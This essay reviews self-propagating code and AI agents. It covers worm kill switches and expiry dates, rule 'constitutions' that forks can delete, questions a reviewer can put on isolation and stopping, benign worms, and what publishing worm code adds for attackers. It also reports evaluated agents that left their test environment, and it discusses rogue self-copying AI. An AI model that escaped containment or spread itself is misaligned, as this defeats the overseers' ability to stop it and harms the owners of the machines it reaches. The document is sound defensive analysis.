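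Stuxnet also had limits on copying. An infected memory stick could pass the worm to no more than three computers, and on 24 June 2012 the worm stopped spreading by memory stick. Lemos (2012), in *Stuxnet Includes Expiration Date to Halt Spread of Malware*, quotes a researcher at the security company Kaspersky who thought the authors had chosen that date to end the mission. If so, they set the expiry to suit the mission rather than to protect bystanders. It came three years after the first attacks and about two years after security companies had found the worm.

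Unlike the PARC command and Morris's warning, the expiry date didn't require a message to reach any copy, so it would have worked even on a machine that nobody knew about. However, an expiry date does nothing until it arrives, and it relies on the infected machine's clock.

#### NotPetya's spread beyond Ukraine

NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine in June 2017. It entered organisations through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and then spread within their internal networks rather than across the internet. The targeting mostly worked, measured by the number of machines infected. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that 75% of the infections were in Ukraine, but with roughly 660,000 infections in total, that still leaves about 165,000 elsewhere.

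The limit failed because a company's network can cross a border. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on one computer in its Ukrainian operation, which was enough to let NotPetya into its networks. Halstead and Righetti draw their damage estimate from a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, which counted $1.8 billion in direct losses at eight firms outside Ukraine and another $7.3 billion in lost revenue at uninfected companies further down their supply chains.

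NotPetya was confined only by the choice of target, and it had no mechanism for responding when it spread elsewhere. An agent would have the same weakness if its author limited it to "our own network" without checking what that network connects to. A university laboratory may share a login system with a hospital, and a company's test account may hold passwords for its customers' machines.

#### The domain that stopped WannaCry

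WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017. Each copy first tried to contact an unregistered web domain, and it went on to encrypt files and infect other machines only if the attempt failed. About seven hours into the attack, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the domain, and the outbreak largely ended.

MalwareTech (2017) did not know that registering the domain would stop the worm. In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*, he explained that he routinely registered domains that malware tried to contact, several thousand of them in the previous year, to count infected machines and warn their owners. A colleague at first told him that the registration had set off the encryption. He learned otherwise by running the worm on a test machine twice, once with the domain reachable and once without.

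Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why the check was there. MalwareTech thought it was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Some test systems answer every internet request, so a reply from a domain that does not exist would reveal that a researcher was watching. Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 study for the security company Sophos, also considers this more likely than a deliberate kill switch, a mechanism for stopping every running copy. Grooten (2017), in *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero*, found neither explanation satisfactory, because there were much better ways to do either job and somebody was bound to register the domain quickly. If the check was a safeguard, whoever registered the domain first would control it.

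The kill switch could also fail dangerously, because any copy of the worm that could not reach the domain kept going. Network administrators often block domains associated with malware, so the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks, had to tell them to leave this one reachable. Salim Neino, the head of Hutchins's employer Kryptos Logic, told a congressional hearing that unidentified attackers were constantly trying to disable the switch by knocking the company's servers offline. According to *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic* (Neino, 2017), those servers blocked more than 60 million infection attempts in the first month, including about 275,000 at a single American hospital over two days. Somebody had to run and defend the kill switch for years. Mackenzie quotes one of the people who registered the domain as saying that it prevented about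 60 million more activations in June 2019 alone.

The day after the outbreak, MalwareTech warned that someone could remove the kill-switch check and try again. A version without it appeared on 14 May, two days after the attack began. By late 2018 altered versions had almost entirely replaced the original in Sophos's records, where only 40 of 5.1 million detections over three months were of the original file. All 2,725 altered files that Mackenzie's team obtained bypassed the kill switch. People other than the original authors seem to have made the changes by editing the finished program without its source code. The part of the program that encrypted files was broken in all 2,725, which is why a worm with no working kill switch could circulate for years without causing a second disaster.

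### Rules that every copy inherits

Makers of self-propagating agents can try to contain them through the agents' instructions. Each Automaton agent passes its children a written "constitution" of three rules, ranked in order. The first forbids the agent to harm people, deploy malicious code or compromise another system without authorisation. It overrides every other goal, including the agent's survival, and requires the agent not to act if it is unsure whether an action would cause harm. The second requires the agent to earn its living honestly, and the third forbids deception. Conway Research describes the rules as immutable.

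Automaton's laws can be called immutable only in the software as shipped. The program prevents the agent from editing the file that contains them, but anyone with a copy of the repository can edit it. At least one copy already exists on GitHub under another account, with the same README and claim of immutability, and its owner can delete a law without anyone's consent. WannaCry's kill switch lasted two days against people who did not have the source code, but Automaton's users get the source code and installation instructions.

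The constitution may also fail in unaltered copies, because a language model has to interpret the laws. In the trials by Zhang and colleagues, two Claude models resolved the same conflict between task and instructions differently. Automaton creates a similar conflict when money runs short, which is also when it switches to a cheaper and probably less capable model. The meaning of "authorization" is also open to interpretation: an agent that finds a working password in a shared folder has to decide whether that amounts to permission, and its child may decide differently.

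Unlike the older worms, agents can also look for routes their authors never considered. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment. If a leading laboratory can misjudge how well its agents are isolated, a reviewer should not accept a paragraph of instructions in place of isolation.

Inherited rules are still useful because they prevent accidents by honest users. Someone who downloads an agent to see what it does will probably run it with its default settings. If those settings forbid copying onto other people's machines, that person is less likely to cause an intrusion by mistake. The rule is worth including even though a criminal would delete it. A saboteur could have removed the PARC emergency command, but it was very useful to two researchers who wanted to stop their own worm.

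Halstead and Righetti's survey of security experts and forecasters offers some indirect support. Respondents noted that safeguards on AI models, such as refusals, would mainly hinder less skilled attackers, while sophisticated ones could probably get around them. The survey had only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and it asked about proprietary models, whose safeguards run on the company's own computers. A rule in a public repository is easier to remove, so it probably hinders unskilled attackers less than those safeguards would.

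The reply therefore holds for accidents, but such limits do little to reduce misuse. Authors should include them, and reviewers should give credit for the protection they offer honest users while assuming that anyone hostile will remove them. Cohen's complaint that prohibitions bind only trustworthy people also needs qualifying. Trustworthy people are the most likely to run an experimental program openly on a shared network, so a limit that binds only them can still prevent real damage.

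Some default limits protect honest users better than others. A law against unauthorised copying depends on the model recognising a violation. A program that can copy itself only to machines on a list, and comes with that list empty, does not depend on the model's judgement, because it can spread only to machines the user has named. Limits outside the program are stronger still, such as a hosting account that allows three machines or a password that expires after a day. Like the PARC machines, which had to accept a restart before a worm could use them, these limits hold even if the agent ignores its instructions. But they belong to a particular account or network, so a stranger who downloads the code does not receive them.

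### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can ask an author the following questions about isolation, stopping and expiry. If the author plans to publish the code, each question needs two answers, one for the author's own setup and one for a fork that someone else has edited.

1. What, apart from the program's own rules, prevents a copy from reaching an outside machine? The best answer is a separate network with no outside connection. An agent that calls a hosted model can't run on one, because it has to reach the provider, so the author should list every outside service the test network can contact. A local open-weight model removes that need, which makes an agent easier to isolate in a laboratory, although no provider could cut it off if it got out.

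2. Who else depends on the machines, accounts and passwords within the agent's reach? The author should have traced the connections and not relied on the name of the network. If other people do depend on them, they should have agreed to the test, or the author should move it elsewhere.

3. Which model did the author use to test the isolation, and when? A barrier that held against a weak model in January may not hold against a strong one in December. Someone other than the author should also have tried to get past it.

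4. Who can stop every copy, and has anyone tried it? The author should have run a drill that included a crashed copy, an overloaded machine and a copy cut off from the others. The stop command should not depend on a channel that the copies themselves could clog.

5. How would the author know how many copies exist? The count should come from something outside the agents, like the PARC worm watcher, because a faulty copy may not report itself. The author should also set in advance the number at which the test ends.

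6. What happens to a copy that loses contact with whoever is in charge? It should stop. A copy that needs fresh permission every hour becomes harmless soon after its connection fails, whereas WannaCry carried on unless it could reach the domain. If stopping depends on a server, the author should say who will maintain it, who will pay for it, and for how long.

7. Does the expiry date apply to the whole line of copies or only to each one? A limit of 24 hours per copy is no limit at all if every copy can start another on its last day with a fresh clock. Children should inherit the original deadline, and the author should set it by how long the test needs.

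8. What will be left to repair once the copies have stopped? The author should have backups of the test machines and someone available to restore them, and should know which passwords to change and which rented servers to close.

An author can have good answers to all eight questions for a closed laboratory and none for a fork run by a stranger. The laboratory answers are enough to justify running the experiment, but the author then has to justify publishing the code on other grounds, such as its benefit to defenders or how little it adds to what attackers already have.

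## Whether a helpful purpose justifies code that spreads itself

The most ambitious argument for publishing self-propagating code is that the spreading itself does good. A worm meant to help, for instance by patching the machines it reaches, is called a benign worm. Programmers have proposed such worms since the 1980s and released several, so a new proposal can be judged against decades of debate and a few real releases, whose results were mostly discouraging.

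### Cohen's benevolent viruses

Fred Cohen, whose virus tests had alarmed his university's administrators, became the best-known defender of the idea of a benevolent virus. In Alive's *Interview with Fred Cohen*, he said that a benevolent virus is one that somebody uses for good purposes. He added that good and bad are relative, so even a very malicious virus could look beneficial to the side that used it against an enemy.

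Most of his examples were tamer. A maintenance virus would do chores that an administrator otherwise did by hand, such as deleting temporary files, and it would copy itself around the network so that nobody had to install it on each machine. He thought it was otherwise a program like any other. IT World Canada's *Viruses* also describes a more ambitious plan of his. Most computers are idle most of the time, and programs that could move and multiply would find and use this spare capacity to work on very large problems in parallel. The Xerox PARC worms had already done something similar with one site's idle machines.

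Cohen told Alive that, because of his views, colleagues had tried to block his research grants and a conference had censored his paper on benevolent viruses. WeLiveSecurity's *worms and leeches* (2008) confirms that antivirus researchers generally reacted to the idea with distaste. Cohen argued that it was unethical to deny that benevolent viruses existed when everyone had seen published examples.

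### Bontchev's objections and conditions

In *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, a 1994 paper from the University of Hamburg's Virus Test Center, Bontchev says much of the quarrel was about the meaning of "virus". Cohen's mathematical definition is so broad that it covers a compiler compiling its own source code, and even a disk-copying program used to copy the disk it is on. Under that definition, useful viruses obviously exist. Most other people meant a program that enters machines uninvited, and such a program can't be justified by pointing out that a compiler is harmless.

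Bontchev asked the members of Virus-L, an online forum about computer viruses, for every reason they could think of to object to viruses with a helpful purpose. He sorted the answers into twelve objections, half of them technical.

The first technical objection is lack of control. An author can't predict where a virus will go or test it on every system it may reach, some of which may not exist yet. If it has a bug, the author has no good way to recall the copies. Antivirus programs that watch for any change to a file will flag a helpful virus too, and a false alarm can take as much time to deal with as a real infection. Each copy uses memory, disk space and processor time. Some programs check themselves for changes and refuse to run once a virus has modified them. A program that doesn't copy itself could do the same job without these risks.

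Four objections were legal or ethical. Changing other people's data without permission is generally unethical and in many countries illegal, whatever the benefit. Owners can also lose technical support. Bontchev's centre heard from a lawyer with poor eyesight who relied on a program that displayed documents in large print. The supplier refused to help until a fairly harmless virus was removed from the machine. An attacker can also add something malicious to a helpful virus and let the virus spread it. Finally, irresponsible virus writers can cite helpful viruses as an excuse, as some already did with Cohen's work. Bontchev treated the last two objections, that a virus undermines people's trust in their own machines and that the word "virus" has a bad name, as misunderstandings to work around.

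Bontchev thought that even a virus that asks the user's permission before each infection could be dangerous. He imagined a hospital computer that urgently has to run a program to keep a patient alive. If the virus halts the program to ask for permission and nobody is there to answer, the patient could die.

Cohen's maintenance virus did better than the other proposals Bontchev tested. It ran only on machines where someone had placed an invitation file, and it stopped copies of itself that did too little work, which was supposed to limit their number. But the virus checked only the file's name, and an attacker could easily edit the script to skip the check. Each machine could also delete its own temporary files on a schedule, so the copying added risk and traffic for no gain.

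Bontchev did not conclude that all replicators were bad. He would accept one that met roughly these conditions:

- It does nothing by default. The owner of a machine must ask for it with a signed request, and the program and the machine must each prove their identity to the other.
- It is self-contained, leaves other software alone, and runs as a single copy on each machine.
- It uses few resources compared with the benefit it brings.
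- Its author can send signed updates and stop orders to every copy, and each administrator can shut down the local one.
- Users can get a full account of how it has spread and what it has done on their systems.
- Self-copying does the job better than an ordinary program would.

Bontchev's best example was a kind of antivirus package that companies already used. Whenever a workstation logged in to the network, the package checked which version the workstation was running and offered any newer one. A user who declined the update could not use the network. Bontchev counted this as a worm because the package copied parts of itself from machine to machine, though he admitted that most people would not.

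Most of these conditions are now ordinary practice. Phones, browsers and operating systems check the signatures on their updates and keep a record of what they have installed. The conditions were therefore realistic, but their success strengthens the objection that replication is unnecessary, because these updates don't need to spread from machine to machine. *Viral Morality*, an essay that cites Bontchev, makes a similar point about proposed viruses. An operating-system upgrade that spread as a virus might not reach every machine, and a virus that managed a network might not provide reliable feedback.

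### Consent and patch management

In *Benevolent Worms*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2008) argued, as he had since 2000, that it is good to patch people's machines without annoying them but not without their consent, however useful the patch. He also thought that making a program a better worm makes it a worse way to distribute software. Good software distribution lets people choose options, adapts to each machine, is easy to stop or undo, and makes it easy to know what is installed where, and each of these features makes a worm spread less well.

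Outsiders also can't tell why a machine is out of date. One reader of Schneier's post kept an old iMac on an early version of its operating system because he was rebuilding a program that ran on it. A worm meant to help by updating the iMac would have spoiled his work.

Other readers defended benign worms. One compared a vulnerable server to a fire and argued that its owner has no right to stop the fire brigade from putting it out. The comparison has some force, since infected machines do attack other people's. But a fire brigade acts under public authority and has to answer for the damage it does, while an anonymous worm author does neither. The same reader considered requiring a legal process first but rejected it as too slow for so many machines. Another argued that a benign worm could enter only machines that a malicious one would have entered anyway. But a benign worm could also enter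 machines that no malicious worm would have reached in time. The argument also depends on the benign worm doing less harm than the malicious one, and a patch that restarts a critical server can do more damage than a worm that leaves it running.

Such proposals came from real frustration. eWeek's *Up With Good Worms* complained that attackers were mostly exploiting old holes in tens of thousands of systems, although patches had been available for months or years.

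However, Schneier's criticism did not fit the research he was criticizing. He was responding to a magazine report about work at Microsoft, and readers of the paper objected that it studied how information can spread efficiently without a central server. It did not propose patching anyone's machine without permission. His argument about consent still holds, but it applies to how code gets into a machine, not to whether files travel between machines.

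Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White Worms Don't Work*, argued that consent makes the worm unnecessary. An owner who is willing to install something that lets a benign worm in could instead install a patch-management program, which waits for an administrator's instructions and carries them out. Patch management covers exactly the machines enrolled in it, is easier to test, and can be faster than any worm because it doesn't have to search for targets. If the owner is not willing, the worm's author commits a crime by putting it on the machine, and a damaging worm that crossed a border could look like an act of war.

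This dilemma is hard to avoid on a company network, where somebody is in charge of the machines, but it is weaker for equipment that nobody manages. Patch management can't protect a cheap camera whose maker has stopped issuing updates and whose owner doesn't know that it runs software. The later benign worms mostly targeted devices like these.

### What benign worms did in practice

In the summer of 2001, the Code Red worms infected hundreds of thousands of Microsoft web servers. That September, two programmers published the source code of counter-worms on a security mailing list. Code Green searched the internet for vulnerable servers, removed the back door that one version of Code Red had left, and patched the hole. CRclean waited for an infected server to attack it, then entered that server through the same hole and cleaned it. It therefore added less traffic than Code Green would have,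 but it still changed other people's machines without permission. Weaver and Ellis list Code Green among worms that were written, not those that were released, and CRclean is not known to have caused an outbreak either. The two worms therefore show what people were willing to publish, but provide little evidence of what such worms do in practice.

Welchia, also called Nachi, did spread. Slashdot (2003) readers were discussing it by 18 August 2003, while Blaster was spreading through Windows machines. Welchia removed Blaster and installed the patch that blocked Blaster. But to find new machines, it sent test messages so fast that they congested local networks, whereas Blaster's traffic was ordinary and slow. According to Weaver and Ellis, Welchia, not Blaster, disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet.

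Welchia was probably not benign. It also opened a back door on the machines it patched, and Weaver and Ellis think its author wanted to keep rivals out and remove a competitor that made the machines unstable. Owners who saw Blaster disappear could not have known this. One Slashdot reader predicted that worm writers would start patching the hole their worms had used so cleaning worms could not follow. By 2006, Weaver and Ellis described this as standard procedure.

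Linux.Wifatch has a better claim to good intentions. It spread to tens of thousands of home routers and similar devices, mainly by trying weak passwords. Symantec reported in 2015 that it removed other malware, closed the remote-login service it had probably used to get in, and left a message telling the owner to change the password and update the device. Its anonymous authors then published source code. Nobody reported serious damage, but Wifatch kept a back door for its authors, so owners had to trust strangers. Restarting a device removed Wifatch, and if the password was still weak, another worm could then infect the device.

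Hajime, which researchers found in October 2016, targeted the same kinds of devices as the Mirai worm. It blocked several routes Mirai used and displayed a message in which its author claimed to be securing systems. Researchers found no attack code, but they did find that the author could send new modules to every infected device. Kaspersky counted about 300,000 infected devices in 2017. Whatever the author intended, one unknown person controlled a very large network, and others had only the message as assurance of its purpose.

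BrickerBot protected the internet by destroying insecure devices, overwriting their storage and cutting off their connections, often permanently. Its author, known as Janit0r, claimed that it had hit more than ten million devices by the end of 2017, but nobody has confirmed that figure. It was not strictly a worm, because a destroyed device can't pass anything on. The owners, most of whom had simply bought a badly made product, lost their routers or cameras for the public's benefit.

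Wifatch comes closest to a success, but the lack of complaints about it is weak evidence that it did no harm. People whose router misbehaves usually restart or replace it, and few would trace the fault to a worm designed to help.

### Races between a worm and its cure

A counter-worm also has to arrive in time. The usual model of a spreading worm is the logistic equation:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines, N is the number of vulnerable ones, and β is the number of machines each copy would infect per hour if no others were infected. At first I is tiny compared with N, so the bracket is close to 1 and the worm grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/β hours. Later, most attempts hit machines that already have the worm, and growth stops.

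Suppose a malicious worm and a counter-worm each start on one machine and double every hour, but the counter-worm starts five hours late. The malicious worm is already on 2⁵ = 32 machines when the counter-worm starts. Five hours later, the malicious worm is on 1,024 machines and the counter-worm is on 32. The malicious worm stays on 32 times as many machines throughout the early growth. If a machine that has caught either worm is closed to the other, both worms run out of targets at the same time, so the ratio holds to the end and the counter-worm gets about 3% of the machines.

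Weaver and Ellis got much the same result from a simulation with 300,000 vulnerable machines. They released the counter-worm once the malicious one had infected 0.01% of the machines, or 30, and it saved less than 3% in the median of 100 runs. At the scanning speed they assumed, the malicious worm's head start was only about four minutes. When they waited until 0.1% or more were infected, the counter-worm made almost no difference. Even a counter-worm released at the same instant as the malicious one could be expected to save only half the machines. Giving the counter-worm a list of targets would speed it up, but whoever writes the malicious worm can do the same.

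If the counter-worm can also enter machines that already have the malicious worm, it can spread through the whole population and always defeats the malicious worm eventually, however late it starts. In *Worm vs. Worm* (2004), Castaneda, Sezer and Xu proposed mounting this kind of counter-attack by converting a captured worm into one that removes the original, and their simulations suggested that this could work. But if attackers close the hole they used, the counter-worm can no longer enter the infected machines.

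Even if the helpful worm eventually displaces the malicious one, it can be too late to prevent the damage. With a million vulnerable machines and the same five-hour delay, the malicious worm would be running on about 70% of them at its peak, some 22 hours after its release. If it encrypts files on arrival, removing it won't restore them. And if someone can make a malicious worm helpful by replacing the part that acts on arrival, someone else can use the same method to make a benign worm malicious once its source code is public.

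Patches work much better when they don't have to break into machines. In *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005) studied networks in which dedicated servers pass alerts to one another. An alerted server filters out the worm's traffic and distributes patches to the machines in its part of the network. Whether this limits the worm depends on the relative speeds of the worm, the alerts and the patch downloads.

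The servers can greatly limit the worm's spread if they patch machines quickly. Suppose the worm doubles every hour, and the servers patch each machine, infected or not, at a random time that averages ten hours. The worm can then grow at most about 54-fold before it starts to shrink after about 19 hours. Without patches, it could have grown more than 500,000-fold in that time. If the average patching time is one hour, the worm shrinks immediately. These figures assume that a patch is available from the start and also cures infected machines.

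Starting from many places at once also explains some figures from a news article that Schneier quoted in an earlier post, also called *Benevolent Worms*. The simulated networks contained honeypots, decoy machines that catch a virus and trigger the spread of a fix. When honeypots made up 0.4% of the machines, the virus infected 5% of a network of 50,000 but only 0.001% of a network of 200 million. Those are similar numbers of machines, 2,500 and 2,000. In either network, a virus that picks its targets at random hits a honeypot after about 250 attempts on average. But the larger network needs 800,000 honeypots, which somebody would have to install and maintain. The article also assumed that the fix would work properly, which Schneier thought was the real problem.

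These models count infected machines and leave out most of what went wrong in practice. They have no term for the traffic that made Welchia so disruptive, for patches that break something, for owners who object, or for false alarms. Weaver and Ellis put the best worm detectors of the time at just over one false alarm a day, so a counter-worm that launched automatically would launch about once a day when there was no worm to fight. The models also assume that a single fix makes a machine safe. The Toronto worm generates a new attack for each target, so patching one hole may still leave a machine open to it through another.

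### Defensive replicators against rogue AI

AI agents have revived the idea of fighting one replicator with another. In a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer considered how governments might respond to a rogue AI that had spread across the world's computers. One option was to release other software that would hunt it down or compete with it for computing power. The others were to shut down the internet or to set off nuclear weapons at high altitude to destroy electronics. All three are last resorts for a catastrophe, so the fact that a benign worm looks mild next to the other two doesn't help justify publishing a defensive replicator now.

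A more modest proposal is an "immune system" of defensive agents that would find and stop agents copying themselves out of control. Supporters argue that since anyone can start a self-copying agent, starting helpful ones should be easy. Critics reply that the body recognises its immune cells and keeps them supplied, whereas a hosting company would treat a defensive agent like any other unexplained customer. Defensive agents would also spend part of their resources on defence, so agents that only survive and multiply would tend to outgrow them. And if the copies change over time, some may become harmful, much as immune cells can turn cancerous.

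Finding the right targets would also be difficult. A defensive agent normally can't read another agent's instruction files, so it would have to judge by behaviour, such as renting servers, copying files and opening accounts, all of which legitimate deployment software also does. The companies that supply the models and servers can see much more of this activity than a self-propagating agent could.

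One suggested remedy is to give defensive agents credentials. A trusted organisation would sign each agent's identity and a time stamp, and the agent would shut down when its credential expired. This resembles the signature system Bontchev described in 1994, and it runs into Weaver and Ellis's dilemma. A provider willing to check the credential could cut off the rogue agents itself, so no defensive agent would need to spread. The hard cases are machines that no cooperating provider can reach, such as a hijacked computer running an open-weight model, and a defensive agent could get into those only by breaking in.

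### Whether authorised copying answers the objections

Authorised copying meets Schneier's objection about consent. It does less about the others.

| Objection | Does authorised copying answer it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Owners have not agreed | Yes | Owners must be able to withdraw their agreement |
| The author can't control the spread | Mostly | The list of permitted machines may contain errors |
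| Copies use up resources | Partly | Owners can set limits, but other people may share the network |
| Bugs spread with the code | No | All the permitted machines can fail together, as they did at Xerox PARC |
| Attackers can alter the code | Not once it is public | A fork can leave out the permission check |
| An ordinary program could do the job | No | The author must show what self-copying adds |

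Errors in the list are a bigger problem for a worm than for other tools. With a vulnerability scanner, a wrong entry affects only the machines it covers, but a worm takes the wrong entry along to every new machine. Weaver and Ellis discuss a proposal for controlled worms, called nematodes, which would follow a map of permitted routes between network addresses. Many private networks use the same addresses, so a laptop that moves from one office to another could carry the worm into a stranger's network where every address appears to be on the map. The permission should therefore belong to a particular machine that can prove its identity, as Bontchev proposed, and not to an address.

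Bontchev also thought that such a replicator would give attackers little help. Because it waits for an invitation, its source code contains no method of getting into machines uninvited, and an attacker would still have to persuade people to invite it. This reasoning is sound for an ordinary program, but an agent gets much of its ability from its model. If someone deletes the permission check and changes the instructions, the agent may be able to work out its own way into other machines, even if its repository contains no exploits. A reviewer should therefore test the agent with the check removed before accepting that it is safe to publish.

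A few jobs may call for copying code from machine to machine. One of Schneier's readers suggested a server farm so large, and changing so often, that no central map of it stays complete. Each server could pass a patch to the others it finds. But only the patch has to travel, because a fixed program on each server can check the patch's signature and install it. The job doesn't require an agent that can write its own plans and start more agents.

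An author publishing a self-propagating agent for patching should name machines that a central service can't reach, explain why passing a signed file between them wouldn't be enough, and show that the machines' owners have agreed to receive the agent. If there are no such machines, the agent may still be worth studying in a closed laboratory, but its helpful purpose doesn't justify publishing it.

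## What publication adds for attackers and defenders

Most people who publish self-propagating code argue that defenders will learn from it and that attackers could have obtained something similar anyway. Both claims are about the marginal effect of the release, meaning what it adds to what attackers and defenders could already do. Releasing a frightening worm may change little if every capable attacker already has a better one. An unremarkable fragment of code can do great harm if it was the one part many attackers lacked.

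### How to estimate a marginal effect

To estimate what publication adds, the author has to compare what would happen with and without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so the author has to work out who would behave differently if the code were public. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the main things to consider, though it is about AI research in general and was written before language models could run as useful agents.

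How much publication helps attackers depends first on "counterfactual possession", meaning whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another. It also depends on whether they can use the knowledge, which requires finding it, understanding it and having whatever else the attack needs. Publication therefore most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to produce it. It adds little for a state agency that could write the same worm in a week, and nothing for someone who can't install software.

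Who gains from publication depends on what the author publishes. An idea mostly helps skilled people who had not thought of it. Finished code adds little for them, since they could rebuild it from a description, but it also helps people with much less skill.

To judge how much publication helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already had the knowledge, whether they could use it, how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how much effort and money it would take to put that solution into use. A company that learns of a flaw in its website can fix it for everybody at once. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, although publishing was normal in his own field, computer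 security.

Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that the articles that remained after filtering with its detector were harder to detect. A public detector for self-propagating agents would likewise let attackers test a new version before using it.

It helps to express what publication adds for attackers as time saved. An author might judge that the code saves a state agency two days and a professional criminal two months, and gives a hobbyist something they would never have built. The same estimate for defenders should include only what they could not learn from a written description or a captured copy.

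Authors often argue that somebody else will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument, because a field in which everyone accepted it would hold nothing back. They want authors to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. That seems right for work that nobody has published yet. Shevlane and Dafoe would also exclude the argument that a new publication adds little to earlier ones. This exclusion is harder to accept, because a field can't withdraw what is already public, and an author who repeats it in a form that is no easier to use adds little.

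### Why code that spreads itself may be different

Publishing a software flaw often helps defence, especially if the maker has had time to prepare a patch. The maker can usually write one within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that the same holds for AI research, and tentatively conclude that publishing it would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that much AI misuse exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This reason applies only partly to worms, because they attack computers, but there are other reasons why publishing one could harm security.

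Publishing self-propagating agent code may give defenders nothing specific to patch. When someone reports a flaw, one company learns what to fix. But an agent that works out its own way into each machine, as the Toronto worm did, exploits whatever flaws and weak passwords it finds. Defenders mostly learn from its publication that they should fix all of them, which they already knew.

One user is also enough to cause an outbreak. With most attack tools, the harm grows with the number of people who use them, but a worm does its own copying. Suppose *n* people download the code and each independently has a probability *p* of letting it loose, deliberately or by accident. The probability that at least one of them does is

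1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1,000 people download self-propagating agent code and each independently has a 0.1% chance of letting it loose, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. The author therefore has to consider the least careful person who will download the code rather than the typical one.

Someone who runs self-propagating code may mean no harm. Shevlane and Dafoe deal mainly with deliberate attacks, but they mention the Morris worm as a case in which a technology did damage its user had not intended. They point out that in such cases the technology itself can be fixed, including before publication. Safe default settings protect careless users, so developers of self-propagating code can reduce the harm from a release in a way that developers of a deliberate attack tool can't.

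A stronger model makes the same published agent more capable, but it also makes such an agent easier for anyone to write, so publishing one adds less. Publication probably adds the most while freely available models are good enough to run the agent but not to build it.

### Mirai

Mirai is the best-measured worm whose source code became public. It appeared on 1 August 2016 and spread among cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying a short list of common and factory-set passwords. Its operator controlled the infected devices as a single network, called a botnet, and used it to flood websites with traffic until they failed. On 30 September, someone using the name Anna-senpai posted the source code on a hacking forum.

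*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) combines seven months of data from many sources, which makes it possible to compare the periods before and after Mirai's source code was released. Before the release, Mirai had already infected 200,000 to 300,000 devices and attacked the French hosting company OVH and the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs. The 24 different versions that people had uploaded to a malware database by then show that its makers were already improving it steadily.

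After Mirai's code was released, the number of operators appears to have grown. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, and 48 new sets of usernames and passwords between November and February. On 21 October, three weeks after the release, a flood of traffic hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and others. The commands came from a different group of servers than the one that ran the original botnet. That group became the largest by one measure. Its copies of Mirai showed no sign of further development, so its operator seems to have succeeded with the code more or less as published.

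The number of infected devices did not grow in the same way. Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak* (2016) reported on 19 October that the release had more than doubled the size of the botnet. The hourly counts by Antonakakis and colleagues peaked briefly at 600,000 in late November, when one variant began using a flaw in home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February. The two sources may have measured different things, since devices often change their internet addresses and counting addresses exaggerates a botnet's size.

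Competition among operators probably limited the number of infected devices. Mirai removed rival malware from each device it entered, so the new operators were competing for much the same cameras and routers. They also attacked one another, and 47 of the 484 control-server addresses were targets of Mirai floods. Publication seems to have increased the number of operators more than the number of infected devices. The added operators still did harm, because each had different grudges and customers.

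The evidence that publication caused the copies is strong. The later password lists all descend from the one in the released code, and the Dyn attack very probably used that code. It is less clear that withholding the code would have reduced the total number of floods. Mirai's password-guessing method was simple, and an older family of malware had used it with a shorter list. The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers' decoy devices started collecting samples only in November, and they could not prove that each group of servers had a different owner.

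Counting variants can exaggerate the number of attackers. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Fortinet had traced four Mirai-related botnets to one author. It also reported that Mirai and its variants were still growing, even though the developer may have been caught, because the source code was public.

Defenders also used the source code. Antonakakis and colleagues relied on it to work out how Mirai operated, recognise its samples and design their measurements. However, the internet company Akamai had already taken apart captured samples and learned how infected devices communicated with their controllers. The release also created work for defenders. *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) describes a way to tell the many branches apart by extracting settings, attack methods and password lists from samples.

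### Slammer and the leak of EternalBlue

Published code can help someone build a worm even if it contains only part of one. In the summer of 2002, the British researcher David Litchfield demonstrated proof-of-concept code for a flaw he had found in Microsoft's database software, which Microsoft had already patched. In January 2003, the Slammer worm used the same flaw to infect at least 75,000 machines. It carried nothing destructive, but it searched for new targets so fast that its traffic overwhelmed networks. Litchfield recognised his code in the worm and later questioned whether he should keep publishing such examples.

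Litchfield's code clearly contributed to Slammer, but the worm may not have depended on it. The flaw was easy to exploit for someone with the right skills, who could use the patch to work out where to look. Without knowing who wrote Slammer, nobody can tell whether Litchfield saved the author some work or made the worm possible by supplying a part the author could not have written.

The same publication would probably save a well-equipped attacker less time today. Halstead and Righetti cite a 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos model wrote proofs of concept for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the patch. A published example adds little for anyone with unrestricted access to such a model, though it still gives everyone else some help.

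The timing is clearer for EternalBlue, an exploit (code that uses a flaw to take control of a machine) that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had used secretly for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it. Early in 2017 the NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. Two major worms followed within about two and a half months, WannaCry on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June.

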